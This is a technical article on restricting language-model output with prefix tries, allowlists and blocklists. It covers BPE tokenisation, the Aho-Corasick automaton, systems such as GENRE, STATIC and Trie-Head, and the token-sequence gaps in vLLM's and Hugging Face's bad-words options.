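# Constraining Language Model Output with Prefix Tries, and the Limits of String Blocklists

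## Tokens, tries and the two places where a string can be stopped

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. This procedure does not limit the model to a particular set of texts, but many users need to restrict what it can write. A hospital that uses a model to assign diagnosis codes needs it to output only codes from the official catalogue. A company with a public chat service may have a list of words that must never appear. Engineers handle both cases with string constraints, rules that compare the model's output with a list, character by character. A program can enforce such a rule during generation, by removing some of the model's choices, or afterwards, by searching the finished text. A common way to store the list is a prefix trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share one path from the root.

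### How a model writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Real models work in tokens rather than words. A token is a chunk of text, from one byte to several words long, that the model emits in one step. A model's vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can emit. In English, most tokens are roughly words, often with a space attached. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The seven model families tested in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens.

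To produce one token, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary reduced to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a special end-of-sequence token. Joining the characters of the chosen tokens gives the text the user reads.

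Softmax gives every token a positive probability, however low its score (leaving aside rounding in the hardware), so a random draw can pick any token. An instruction in the prompt, such as a request to answer only with a code from the catalogue, changes the scores and may make stray answers rare, but it cannot make them impossible. To rule them out, an engineer has to change the generation loop or check its output.

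### Byte-pair encoding and a toy tokeniser

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and most current ones use byte-pair encoding. Gage published the method in 1994 as a compression technique that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with a single unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. This version starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one token, so the vocabulary size equals the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. Training produces an ordered list of merges, which the tokeniser applies to new text.

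A toy tokeniser will serve for examples throughout. It has four letters, a, b, n and s, and five merges in this order:

1. a + n → an
2. b + an → ban
3. an + a → ana
4. n + a → na
5. ana + s → anas

That makes nine tokens, plus an end-of-sequence token. To encode a word, split it into letters and go down the list.

| Stage | State of "banana" |
|---|---|
| Letters | b, a, n, a, n, a |
| After merge 1 | b, an, an, a |
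| After merge 2 | ban, an, a |
| After merge 3 | ban, ana |

Merges 4 and 5 have no pairs to join, so the encoding of "banana" is [ban, ana]. Textbooks often describe the tokeniser as searching at every step for the highest-ranked merge still available. Cognetta and Okazaki (2025) explain in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* that one pass through the list in order gives the same result, because a merge that uses "an" cannot apply until an earlier merge has made "an".

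The order of the merges can produce unexpected splits. A reader who split "nana" by always taking the longest token from the left would get [na, na]. Byte-pair encoding gives [n, ana], because merge 1 joins the middle two letters before merge 4 is applied. Real tokenisers behave in the same way. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* by Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) includes the example of "Thing", which GPT-2's tokeniser splits into [T, hing] even though both "Th" and "ing" are in the vocabulary. One extra letter can also shift a boundary earlier in the string. For example, the toy tokeniser encodes "bananas" as [ban, anas], which no longer contains the token "ana". Finding a string's tokens therefore requires running the merges.

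A tokeniser always produces the same sequence of tokens for a given string, called the string's canonical tokenisation. For "banana" it is [ban, ana]. The sequence [b, an, ana] also spells "banana", but the tokeniser never produces it, so it is a non-canonical tokenisation. Vieira and colleagues test whether a sequence is canonical by joining its tokens into text, encoding the text again and checking whether the same tokens come back. The sequence [b, an, ana] fails because "banana" encodes to [ban, ana]. A model's training data contains only canonical sequences, but the generation loop picks tokens one at a time and is not restricted to canonical sequences. The number of sequences that spell a given text grows exponentially with its length, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?*.

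### The mask and the trie

Between the softmax and the pick there is room for one more operation, the mask, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero and scales up the rest. Write p(t) for the model's probability of token t, and A for the set of tokens that the rule allows at this step. The new probability p′(t) is:

- p(t) divided by the sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A, if t is in A
- 0, if t is not in A

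If a rule excludes "all" in the four-word example, the other three words have a combined probability of 0.56. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.56 gives "the" 0.59, "your" 0.27 and "that" 0.14. These add up to one, and "the" is still a little more than twice as likely as "your". Software usually gets the same result by replacing the scores of the excluded tokens with minus infinity, which softmax turns into zero. If A is empty, the sum is zero and the formula is undefined, so a constraint must always leave the model at least one allowed token.

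The formula takes A as given. For a list of permitted strings, a prefix trie supplies it. Edward Fredkin coined the word "trie" in 1960, from the middle of "retrieval". The root of the trie represents the empty string. Each branch carries one symbol, and each node represents the string spelled out along the path from the root. A mark on a node shows that a listed string ends there.

Suppose the list is "ban", "banana" and "nab". In a trie of letters, the root has two branches, b and n. The b branch continues through a to n, where a mark shows the end of "ban". It then continues through a, n and a to a second mark at the end of "banana". The n branch runs through a to b and ends in a mark for "nab". The list has twelve letters but the trie has nine branches, because "ban" and "banana" share their first three.

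A trie can hold tokens instead of letters. The canonical tokenisations of the three strings are [ban], [ban, ana] and [na, b], so the root has the branches "ban" and "na". The node after "ban" has a mark and one branch, "ana", while "na" leads to "b". The branches from a node are exactly the tokens that may come next, with the end-of-sequence token added wherever there is a mark. A letter trie needs an extra step to find A, since one token may follow several branches in a row. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) used a token trie to restrict a model to valid entity names, such as Wikipedia article titles, which average six tokens.

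### Two places and two kinds of rule

A decoding-time constraint applies a rule through the mask. A decoded-text filter leaves the generation loop unchanged and checks the text after the tokens have been decoded into characters. Either method can enforce an allowlist, which requires the whole output to be one of the listed strings, or a blocklist, which forbids any listed string from occurring anywhere in the output.

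| | At the mask | On the decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Zero probability for any token that leads off the list | Reject the text unless it equals a listed string |
| Blocklist | Zero probability for any token that would complete a listed string | Reject or edit the text if it contains a listed string |

YouTube applies an allowlist at the mask. Its recommendation model writes short sequences of tokens that identify videos, and Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, describe a deployment that restricts the model to 20 million recent videos. They chose the mask over a filter because the model may use all its available computation on videos that are too old, and a filter would then leave nothing to recommend. Their mask takes 0.25% of the model's running time. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and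 colleagues, 2025) gives content filtering as an example of a blocklist, where an operator wants to keep prohibited words out of a model's replies.

The filter needs only the text, so a customer who reaches a model through a commercial service and never sees the model's scores can still use it. The customer's only way to steer the model towards a permitted answer is to discard the reply and ask again.

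How much steering a model needs depends on the model and the task. Xu and Bouyarmane had six models classify short texts from four public datasets using fixed sets of labels, with and without a trie mask. With the mask, every answer was a valid label. Without it, at least 95% of answers were valid in only 8 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they report on, gave a valid label for only 6.6% of a set of bank customers' questions without the mask. The mask brought that to 100% and raised the share of correct labels from 4.8% to 24.8%. About three quarters of the answers were still wrong, since an allowlist limits the model to the listed answers but leaves it to choose among them.

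The choice between an allowlist and a blocklist matters more than the choice of where to stop a string. An allowlist limits the model to a finite set of outputs that a person can inspect beforehand. With the list "ban", "banana" and "nab", the model can write only those three strings. Even the 2026 catalogue of American diagnosis codes, with 74,719 entries, can be inspected this way. A blocklist excludes only strings that contain a listed entry, so the model can still write any other string, of any length, including ones nobody has read. In the toy alphabet, a ban on "banana" removes one of the 4,096 six-letter strings and eight of the 16,384 seven-letter strings, those with one more letter before or after the word.

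### What the rule is meant to stop

Whether an open set is a problem depends on the purpose of the rule. Suppose a fruit wholesaler lets customers question a language model but does not want them to learn that Tuesday's ship carries bananas, so it puts "banana" on a blocklist. That entry is a string, an exact sequence of six characters. The wholesaler may have meant to block a wording, which stays the same despite a capital letter or a different ending, as in "Banana" or "banana-laden". Or it may have meant to block the information, which a customer could learn from any text that conveys it. "The long yellow fruit gets in on Tuesday" conveys it without the word, and so does a reply in Spanish, or one that replaces each letter with the next in the alphabet and turns "banana" into "cbobob".

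A constraint is sound if it blocks every output that its rule, as written, forbids. If the rule forbids the string "banana", a filter that searches the decoded text for that string is sound, even though it lets through the sentence about the yellow fruit. A mask that blocks only the token sequence [ban, ana] is unsound for the same rule, because the model can still emit [b, an, ana]. If the wholesaler's rule is instead that no customer may learn what is on the ship, the text search is also unsound.

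Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a filter that rejects every output is sound for any blocklist. The drawback is over-blocking, the removal of outputs that the rule was meant to permit. Short entries are usually the cause. If an operator blocks "ban" to keep a model off the subject of prohibitions, the filter will also remove every reply that contains "husband" or "urban", while allowing "prohibited".

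## Allowing only listed strings with a prefix trie

An allowlist enforced through a prefix trie avoids both faults because it permits every listed string and nothing else. It requires a finite list and access to the model's scores at every step.

### The walk through the trie

Before generation starts, a program builds the token trie for the list. It then runs alongside the generation loop:

1. Start at the root.
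2. Collect the tokens on the branches that leave the current node. If the node has a mark, add the end-of-sequence token.
3. Mask every other token in the vocabulary.
4. Let the loop pick one of the remaining tokens.
5. If that is the end-of-sequence token, stop. Otherwise follow its branch to the next node and go back to step 2.

For the list "ban", "banana" and "nab", the walk can pass through five positions.

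| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | ban, na |
| ban | ana, end-of-sequence |
| banana | end-of-sequence |
| na | b |
| nab | end-of-sequence |

Even if the model strongly favours another answer and gives "ban" and "na" a combined probability of only 0.03 at the root, the loop still has to pick one of them.

The marks matter when one listed string begins another, as "get" begins "get_user" in a list of software commands. The node after "get" has both a mark and a branch. The program could never write "get_user" if it always stopped at the first complete string, or "get" if it stopped only where the branches run out. At this node it therefore allows both the end-of-sequence token and the tokens that continue the string, and chooses between them using the model's probabilities.

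### Why the output cannot leave the list

We can prove by induction on the number of tokens that, after every step, the text is a prefix of at least one listed string.

The base case is before the first token, when the text is empty and the program is at the root. The empty string is a prefix of every string.

For the induction step, suppose the text so far matches the path from the root to the current node. The mask gives zero probability to every token that has no branch there, so the next token is either the end-of-sequence token, which adds no text, or a token on a branch. If it is on a branch, the program follows that branch, and the text matches the path to the new node. Every node lies on the path of some listed string, so the text is still a prefix of a listed string.

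The end-of-sequence token is allowed only at a marked node, so an output that ends with it is a complete listed string. The walk cannot get stuck, because an unmarked node lies on the way to a longer string and so has at least one branch. It also cannot run forever, because each token leads one level deeper into a finite tree. These guarantees do not depend on the model's probabilities, so they hold for any model and any prompt, including one that a user wrote to provoke a forbidden answer. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so random sampling can still produce any listed string.

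The output is guaranteed to be a complete string only if the loop runs until the end-of-sequence token. Most services also cap the number of tokens, and an output that hits the cap may be only a prefix. With the toy list and a cap of one token, the model can produce "na", which is not on the list. It can also produce "ban" when it would have gone on to "banana". This second error is harder to notice because "ban" is on the list, so checking the output against the list would not catch it. An engineer can prevent both errors by setting the cap to one more than the token count of the longest listed string, or by rejecting any output that did not end with the end-of-sequence token.

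### The origin in entity retrieval

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* introduced GENRE, the system that brought the token trie to this field. GENRE reads a text and returns the title of the Wikipedia article that a phrase in it refers to. Earlier systems stored a list of numbers for each article and searched for the closest match to the text. GENRE instead uses a language model fine-tuned to write the title, and a trie restricts the model's output to titles that exist.

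The trie for all of Wikipedia, about 6 million titles, has about 17 million internal nodes and takes up 600 megabytes on disk. Scoring every title separately would be too slow, so GENRE uses beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial titles at each step and extends them all. Each partial title has its own position in the trie, so the induction applies to each one. The running time depends on the number and length of the partial titles, not on the size of the list. GENRE sets the probabilities of excluded tokens to zero without scaling up the others, which can change how titles are ranked, but every output is still a listed title.

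The trie also improved accuracy. On six datasets for this task, GENRE's average F1 score (a measure that combines missed and wrong answers, with a maximum of 100) was 79.6 without the constraint, 85.1 with a trie of all Wikipedia titles, and 88.8 with a small trie of likely candidates for each phrase. On eleven datasets for finding relevant articles, the average score rose from 63.0 to 69.7. Nearly half of that gain came from one dataset of web pages, where the score rose from 36.5 to 71.2.

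An operator can add a title to the trie without retraining the model. To test this, the GENRE team collected 50 Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended, and gave the system only their titles. It identified all 19 articles whose title exactly matched the phrase in the text, and 14 of the other 31.

A trie can also constrain only part of an output. In another mode, GENRE copies a document and adds links to it, turning "Leonardo" into "[Leonardo](Leonardo da Vinci)". Outside a link, the model may only copy the next token of the document or open a square bracket. Inside the brackets, it may only copy the next token or close the brackets, and after the closing bracket it must generate a title from the trie. A document can be annotated in far too many ways to list, so the program computes the allowed tokens at each step.

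### Tokens that cross several nodes

A token trie stores one tokenisation of each string and excludes all others. Strings also share a path only where whole tokens match. "Banana" and "bananas" have their first six letters in common, but their tokenisations, [ban, ana] and [ban, anas], share only the first token. Xu and Bouyarmane instead build a trie of characters, which shares every letter of a common prefix and does not depend on how a tokeniser splits the strings. When they extended a list of invented tool names from 100 to 10,000 entries, the number of nodes grew 80-fold in a token trie and 31-fold in the character trie.

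A letter trie is harder to apply because the model still writes tokens, and one token can cross several nodes. In the letter trie for "ban", "banana" and "nab", the allowed tokens at the root are "b", "ban", "n" and "na". After "ban", they are "a", "an", "ana" and the end-of-sequence token. The mask has to remove the token "anas" because its first three letters complete "banana" and no branch continues with "s".

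A token may pass over the mark at the end of one listed string as long as the path continues toward another. For example, the token "get_" is valid at the root if the list contains both "get" and "get_user". If the list contains only "get", the token is invalid because it extends past the end of the path. The induction works as before, except that a token follows a chain of branches instead of a single branch.

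### Finding the valid tokens with Aho-Corasick matching

The simplest way to find the valid tokens is to test the whole vocabulary at every node, which is slow with 151,000 tokens and thousands of nodes. Xu and Bouyarmane noticed that this task is a form of searching a text for many patterns at once, where the tokens are the patterns and the paths through the trie are the text. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published an efficient solution to that problem in 1975.

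The algorithm builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol. Each state stands for the beginning of at least one pattern, and the machine is always in the state for the longest such beginning that matches the most recent characters. It has three parts:

- **Branches** lead from a state to the states with one more character, as in a trie.
- **A failure link** leads from each state to the longest proper ending of its string that also begins a pattern. If there is none, the link leads to the start state.
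- **An output list** at each state names all the patterns that end there.

For each character, the machine follows the matching branch. If there is none, it follows failure links until it finds a state that has one. If even the start state has no matching branch, the machine stays there. It then reports the patterns on the current state's output list. With the toy tokeniser's vocabulary, it reports "ban", "an" and "n" together after reading "ban". It never goes back in the text, however many patterns there are.

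Xu and Bouyarmane's example is a list of three strings, "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". The strings have 44 characters in total, but the trie has only 28 branches, because the strings share the eight branches for "medical_". If the vocabulary consists of "medical", "_bill", "_cod", "_rec", "ing" and "ords", the program builds the automaton from these six tokens. It then goes through the trie and feeds the automaton the character on each branch. When the automaton finds a token, the program counts back by the token's length to the node where the token began, and adds the token to that node's mask.

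| Path so far | State | Token reported | Node where it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | medical | medical | root |
| medical_ | _ | none | |
| medical_bi | _bi | none | |
| medical_bill | _bill | _bill | after "medical" |
| medical_billing | ing | ing | after "medical_bill" |

The program then returns to the node after "medical_", where the trie splits, and restores the automaton's state there, "_". The second path gives "_cod", which also starts at the node after "medical", and then "ing", which starts at the node after "medical_cod". The third path gives "_rec", which again starts at the node after "medical", and then "ords".

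The failure links keep the automaton from missing tokens that overlap. The state "_bi" has a link to "i", the beginning of "ing". If the list also contained "medical_bingo", "_bi" would have no branch for the letter n. The automaton would follow the link to "i", move to "in", and report "ing" one letter later. Overshooting tokens need no special treatment because the path ends before their last character, so the automaton never reports them.

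The finished mask at the root allows only "medical", and the next mask allows "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec". Each of these has a single continuation, followed by the end-of-sequence token. The model therefore has a choice only at the second token, because every other position has one valid token.

With some vocabularies, the walk can get stuck, which could not happen with the token trie. If this small vocabulary also contained "medical_", that token would be valid at the root, but the walk could not continue after it because no token begins with b, c or r. Vocabularies that include every byte as a token avoid this problem, because every branch then has at least one token that follows it.

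Let N be the number of characters in the list, V the size of the vocabulary and ℓ the length of the longest token. Testing every token at every node takes up to N × V × ℓ operations, while the Aho-Corasick method takes about (N + V) × ℓ. With 60,000 characters, 32,000 tokens and a longest token of four characters, the first method takes up to 7.7 billion operations and the second about 368,000. The automaton depends only on the tokeniser, so a program can build it once and reuse it for new lists.

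Below about 1,000 entries, a token trie is quicker to prepare. Xu and Bouyarmane measured both on the 151,000-token vocabulary of the model Qwen3-8B:

| Listed strings | Token trie | Character trie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 ms | 31 ms |
| 1,000 | 37 ms | 35 ms |
| 10,000 | 369 ms | 52 ms |

They also wrongly state that the character trie is the smallest automaton that accepts exactly the listed strings. A smaller one could merge the identical endings of "medical_billing" and "medical_coding". The mistake does not affect the masks, since both automata accept the same strings.

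### Where the speed comes from

Xu and Bouyarmane compared their trie with version 0.1.11 of XGrammar, a general tool that can enforce a list, a data format or a whole grammar. XGrammar computes the mask during generation, while the trie looks up a stored one. In a test with Qwen3-8B and a list of 1,000 tool names such as "slack.get_user", the trie took 0.65 microseconds per step to find the valid tokens, and XGrammar took 5.8. A third tool, LLGuidance, took 85 microseconds per step but only 3 milliseconds to prepare the list, compared with 33 for the trie and 75 for XGrammar.

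For a single user the difference hardly matters, because every method must also apply the mask to the model's scores, which takes about 31 microseconds. In a separate breakdown, the total per step was about 31 microseconds with the trie and 36 with XGrammar.

The gap was much larger when many requests ran together in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The table gives requests completed per second on A100 graphics processors.

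| Requests per batch | Character trie | XGrammar | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 70.4 | 7.4 | 40.4 |
| 128 | 170.5 | 7.6 | 80.3 |
| 256 | 219.4 | 7.5 | 103.8 |

Generation was faster with the trie than without a constraint, because answers stopped at the end of a tool name. They averaged 3.2 tokens, compared with 8.7 for unconstrained generation.

At a batch size of 256, the trie was 29 times as fast as XGrammar. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute a factor of seven to the faster algorithm (their per-step times give nine) and the rest to a simpler path through vLLM. Their other measurements suggest that the algorithm contributed far less. At a batch size of 128, XGrammar spent 0.78 milliseconds per step on masks, while the model's computation took about 10 milliseconds. Removing the mask time would make each step about 8% faster, yet the trie completed 22 times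 as many requests.

Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the serving path. The trie's masks are computed in advance, so vLLM can call a small function that returns the stored mask. XGrammar's requests go through a separate part of vLLM that compiles the list and tracks state for each request. XGrammar's throughput stays near 7.5 requests per second at batch sizes of 32 and above, possibly because requests queue for a step that handles them one at a time.

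A control experiment supports this reading. When Xu and Bouyarmane stored all of XGrammar's masks in advance, looking one up took 0.08 microseconds, the same as with the trie. The trie's advantage came from preparing the masks faster, in 33 milliseconds rather than XGrammar's 6.5 seconds. XGrammar was slower partly because its interface is not designed for that job. Xu and Bouyarmane warn that the factor of 29 is specific to vLLM.

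### Valid answers and correct answers

The same team had Qwen3-8B select tools from lists of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 names, with 100 samples for each list. All of its answers were valid with the trie, compared with 97%, 84%, 89% and 98% respectively without a mask. Unconstrained validity did not decline steadily as the lists grew and was highest on the longest one, although Xu and Bouyarmane describe it as getting worse on long lists.

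A strong model may gain little from the mask. Gemma3 12B gave a valid label 99.6% of the time without the mask when sorting users' requests into 150 categories. The mask raised this to 100%, but the share of correct labels fell from 87.6% to 83.0%, since masking can also change which listed string the model writes.

The most extreme test used the full catalogue of American diagnosis codes. An ordinary automaton hit the 60-second time limit. The trie system produced each answer in about two seconds, and every answer was a real code, but none was correct. On a list of 1,500 invented product names, 4% of the trie system's answers were correct.

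### Tries on accelerators

Recommendation systems need masks for millions of items within a few milliseconds, and an ordinary trie is poorly suited to the chips that run the model. Graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are fast when they apply the same operation to long, contiguous blocks of numbers, but a trie made of linked nodes makes them jump between memory addresses. If the trie stays on the main processor instead, the graphics processor or TPU has to wait for the mask at every token.

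STATIC, the system that Su and colleagues built for YouTube, solves this by flattening the trie into arrays. Their example has three permitted identifiers, 1-2-1, 3-1-2 and 3-1-3. The trie has seven branches, and its nodes have the numbers 0 (the root) to 7. Two arrays list the token on each branch and the node it leads to:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
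| Token | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Next node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

A third array records where each node's branches begin. After the tokens 3 and 1, the walk is at node 4. Its branches begin at position 5, and those of node 5 would begin at position 7, so the chip reads positions 5 and 6. The permitted tokens are 2 and 3, which lead to nodes 6 and 7.

Nodes have different numbers of branches, but the chips work best when every read has the same length. STATIC therefore reads as many entries as the node with the most branches at that level has, and ignores the extra ones. For the first two tokens, where nodes have the most branches, it uses a table of all 2,048 × 2,048 pairs. The arrays for 20 million videos need at most about 1.5 gigabytes, so every chip can hold its own copy.

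Su and colleagues measured how much time each method added per token, using a 3-billion-parameter model on TPUs and the list of 20 million videos.

| Method | Added time per token |
|---|---|
| STATIC | 0.033 ms |
| Hashed table of valid prefixes | 12.3 ms |
| Trie on the main processor | 31.3 ms |
| Binary search of a sorted list | 34.1 ms |

The hashed table also accepted invalid entries 2.1% of the time. STATIC's added time grows little with the size of the list, from 0.023 milliseconds for 100,000 random identifiers to 0.039 milliseconds for 100 million. Its arrays are slower to change because STATIC prepares them offline and cannot yet add individual items while running.

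As with GENRE, the mask can direct a model to items it did not see in training. On a collection of Amazon beauty products, Su and colleagues held back the newest 2% of items and trained a model on the rest. Without a constraint, the model's first suggestion was never the right new product. When they restricted the model to the new products, its first suggestion was right 4.29% of the time, compared with 0.42% for random guesses from the same set.

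Jhaveri, Mor and colleagues at LinkedIn (2026) move the constraint into the model's output stage in *Efficient Wide-Beam Generative Retrieval with Model-Native Trie Decoding and Shared-Context Attention*. Their systems suggest candidates to recruiters and match members' profiles with qualifications. Each result is an identifier of only three tokens, but beam search keeps 1,800 or 2,000 partial identifiers at once. In the older setup, the model computed and stored scores for the entire vocabulary for each partial identifier, and a separate Python program then masked most of them.

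The replacement, Trie-Head, keeps the trie on the graphics processor next to the model's output weights. Yes-or-no tables cover the first two tokens. A full table for the third would need 17 million entries in the application with 256 possible tokens per position, which is manageable. The application with 8,192 would need 550 billion, so it uses a sorted list of valid prefixes with pointers to their permitted endings, much like STATIC's arrays. Trie-Head keeps scores only for tokens that can occur at the current position. It still calculates the softmax total over the whole vocabulary, piece by piece, because beam search has to compare probabilities across different partial identifiers.

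The proof by induction assumes that the trie contains the intended list, and Trie-Head checks this. After a program builds the arrays, it reads all the identifiers back out and compares them with the original list. A server will not start if it receives a malformed file.

Jhaveri and colleagues report response times only for Trie-Head together with a second improvement, which lets the partial identifiers share the work of reading the prompt. With one request at a time on an H200 graphics processor, the time within which 95% of requests finished fell from 308 to 60 milliseconds for qualifications and from 143 to 72 for recruiting. They measured throughput for each part alone, with several requests at a time:

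| Configuration | Qualifications | Recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| Trie-Head alone | 1.21 times the old setup | 1.50 times |
| Shared prompt reading alone | 2.52 times | 1.50 times |
| Both | 4.23 times | 2.37 times |

The configurations ran on different software versions, so the table shows only roughly how much each change contributed to the gain. For qualifications, though, most of the gain clearly came from processing the prompt more efficiently.

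All the identifiers Jhaveri and colleagues checked were valid, but the new system did not return exactly the same ones as the old system. Their results overlapped by 97.5% for qualifications and 93.6% for recruiting. The formulas are equivalent, but the chip adds numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can swap identifiers with nearly equal scores. Rounding cannot add an unlisted identifier, because the trie's branches do not depend on the scores.

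## Forbidding listed strings during generation

The proof that a trie keeps a model's output on the list relies on every output starting at the root. But a banned string such as "banana" can start anywhere in a reply, so a program that enforces a blocklist has to check for the start of a new match at every letter.

### What the program has to remember

If "banana" is the only entry on the blocklist and the model has written "nasban", only the last three letters matter, because "ban" begins the forbidden string and "ana" would complete it. In general, the program needs to store only the longest ending of the text so far that begins a forbidden string. The state of an Aho-Corasick automaton records exactly this, so the automaton can monitor the model's output with the forbidden strings as its patterns.

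For "banana", the automaton has seven states: the start state, "b", "ba", "ban", "bana", "banan", and "banana", which the text must never reach. From "ban", the letter a leads to "bana", b leads to "b" because it may begin a new match, and n or s leads back to the start.

When the list has more than one entry, several matches can be in progress at once. If the list also contains "nab", a text that ends in "bana" is two letters short of "banana" and one letter short of "nab". The automaton is in the state "bana", and a failure link connects that state to "na". A program that followed only the branch for "banana" through a trie would miss "nab" and allow "banab".

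### Banning single tokens

The crudest way to turn a blocklist into a mask is to remove certain tokens for the whole reply. To stop "banana", whose canonical tokenisation is [ban, ana], a program could mask both tokens at every step. Masking them also blocks the canonical tokenisations of "bans", [ban, s], and "nana", [n, ana], and the model can still spell "banana" as [b, an, an, a].

Over-blocking is worse when the forbidden string is a phrase. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word game Taboo in Italian, includes the forbidden phrase "per la miseria". A fixed mask for this phrase also blocks "per" and "la", the Italian words for "for" and "the".

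A single-token ban suits a string that is one token and has no harmless uses. The serving program vLLM has a logit_bias option for this, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the score of any token the user chooses. Adding −100 multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which rules it out in practice.

### Banning a stored sequence of tokens

A sequence ban stores the tokens of the forbidden string in order. It masks only the last token, and only when the others come immediately before it. For [ban, ana], the program masks "ana" when the previous token is "ban" and allows it everywhere else, so "bans" and "nana" are available again. Since the stored tokens always spell the forbidden string, a sequence ban never removes a text that the rule permits.

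The program misses some texts that the rule forbids because it compares tokens, not letters. It allows the sequence [b, an, ana]. It also allows [ban, anas], the canonical tokenisation of "bananas", so the ban can fail even when the model produces canonical tokens.

Two widely used programs work this way. In vLLM, the option bad_words accepts a list of strings and, according to the documentation, blocks only the last token of a corresponding sequence. The source code of version 0.14.0 always masks a one-token word. For a longer word, it compares the most recent tokens of the reply with the word's tokens before the last, and sets the last token's score to minus infinity if they all match.

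A blocklist can also miss a string because it doesn't store every token sequence that produces it. Many tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so "banana" at the start of a reply has different tokens from " banana" in the middle of a sentence. vLLM therefore encodes each entry both with and without a leading space. It always stores the version without the space, but stores the other only if its first token is different and both versions have the same number of tokens.

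That condition does no harm if the tokeniser writes the space as a separate token, because the stored sequence then matches with or without a space before the word. But if a tokeniser has " banana" as a single token and splits "banana" into two, the token counts differ, so vLLM stores only the two-token version and does not block the word's normal form in the middle of a sentence. Typing a space in front of the entry does not help, because vLLM strips leading spaces before it encodes the word. An operator would have to look up the token " banana" and ban it through logit_bias.

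The Transformers library's bad-words option takes lists of token numbers, so users must encode the words themselves, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* (documentation for version 5.9.0). In the example there, GPT-2 continues "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess", or with "bit of a surprise" when "mess" is banned. The example sets the tokeniser to add a space before the word, so the ban covers " mess" but not "mess" at the start of a text. In the entry for a related option, which raises or lowers the score of a sequence, Hugging Face warns that a word has different tokens when a space comes before it. A user who wants to ban both forms has to list both.

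### Reading every token letter by letter

A letter automaton does not depend on which tokens the model uses. Before each step, the program runs the automaton from its current state on the letters of each token in the vocabulary. If the automaton reaches a forbidden string at any letter, even in the middle of the token, the program masks that token. After the model picks one of the remaining tokens, the automaton moves to the state that token leads to.

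The table shows where each of the toy tokeniser's nine tokens leads when "banana" is on the blocklist.

| Token | After "ban" | After "bana" | After "banan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | bana | start | masked |
| b | b | b | b |
| n | start | banan | start |
| s | start | start | start |
| an | banan | start | masked |
| na | start | masked | start |
| ban | ban | ban | ban |
| ana | masked | start | masked |
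| anas | masked | start | masked |

After "ban", the program masks "ana" and "anas", because both complete the forbidden string by their third letter. It allows "an", which leads to "banan". After "bana", it masks only "na", which completes the string. After "banan", only one letter is missing, so the program masks every token that begins with "a". In the other three states it masks nothing, because no token contains all the missing letters.

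The program can find the tokens to mask without spelling out the whole vocabulary. A token completes a match already under way only if it begins with the missing letters. For "banana", these are "ana" after "ban", "na" after "bana", and "a" after "banan". Sorting the tokens alphabetically puts those that begin with the same letters next to each other, so the program can find the whole group with two lookups. If several matches are under way, it follows the failure links and repeats the lookups for each. With "nab" also on the list, the missing letters after "bana" are "na" and "b", so the program masks "na", "b" and "ban". It must also mask, in every state, any token that contains a whole forbidden string.

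As Xu and Bouyarmane point out, the mask depends only on the automaton's current state. A program can therefore compute each mask once and store it. A blocklist of 1,000 eight-letter words needs at most 8,001 states. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens and one bit per token, the masks take up about 151 megabytes, and far less if the program stores only the few tokens that each mask removes. In real systems the automaton reads bytes, as the tokeniser does, so accented letters and emoji need no special treatment.

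Neither bad-words option works like this, but a developer can add the automaton to the Transformers library by supplying a function that receives the tokens so far and returns the ones allowed next. Hugging Face's documentation cites *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* for this feature, which can enforce a blocklist as well as a trie.

### Why no forbidden string can appear

The mask preserves two facts after every step:

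- The text contains no forbidden string.
- The automaton's state is the longest ending of the text that begins a forbidden string.

Both hold before the first token, when the text is empty. Suppose they hold at some later point and the model picks a token that the mask allows. The text before this token contains no forbidden string, so any forbidden string in the longer text would have to end inside the token. The automaton has already read the token letter by letter, and it detects every forbidden string at the letter where the string ends, even one that began several tokens earlier, so the program would have masked the token. The text therefore still contains no forbidden string, and the automaton has moved to the right state.

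This argument holds wherever the token boundaries fall, so the mask stops [b, an, ana] and [ban, anas] as reliably as [ban, ana]. The constraint is sound for the rule as written. Unlike an allowlist, it also holds when the number of tokens is capped, because cutting off the end of a text that contains no listed string cannot introduce one.

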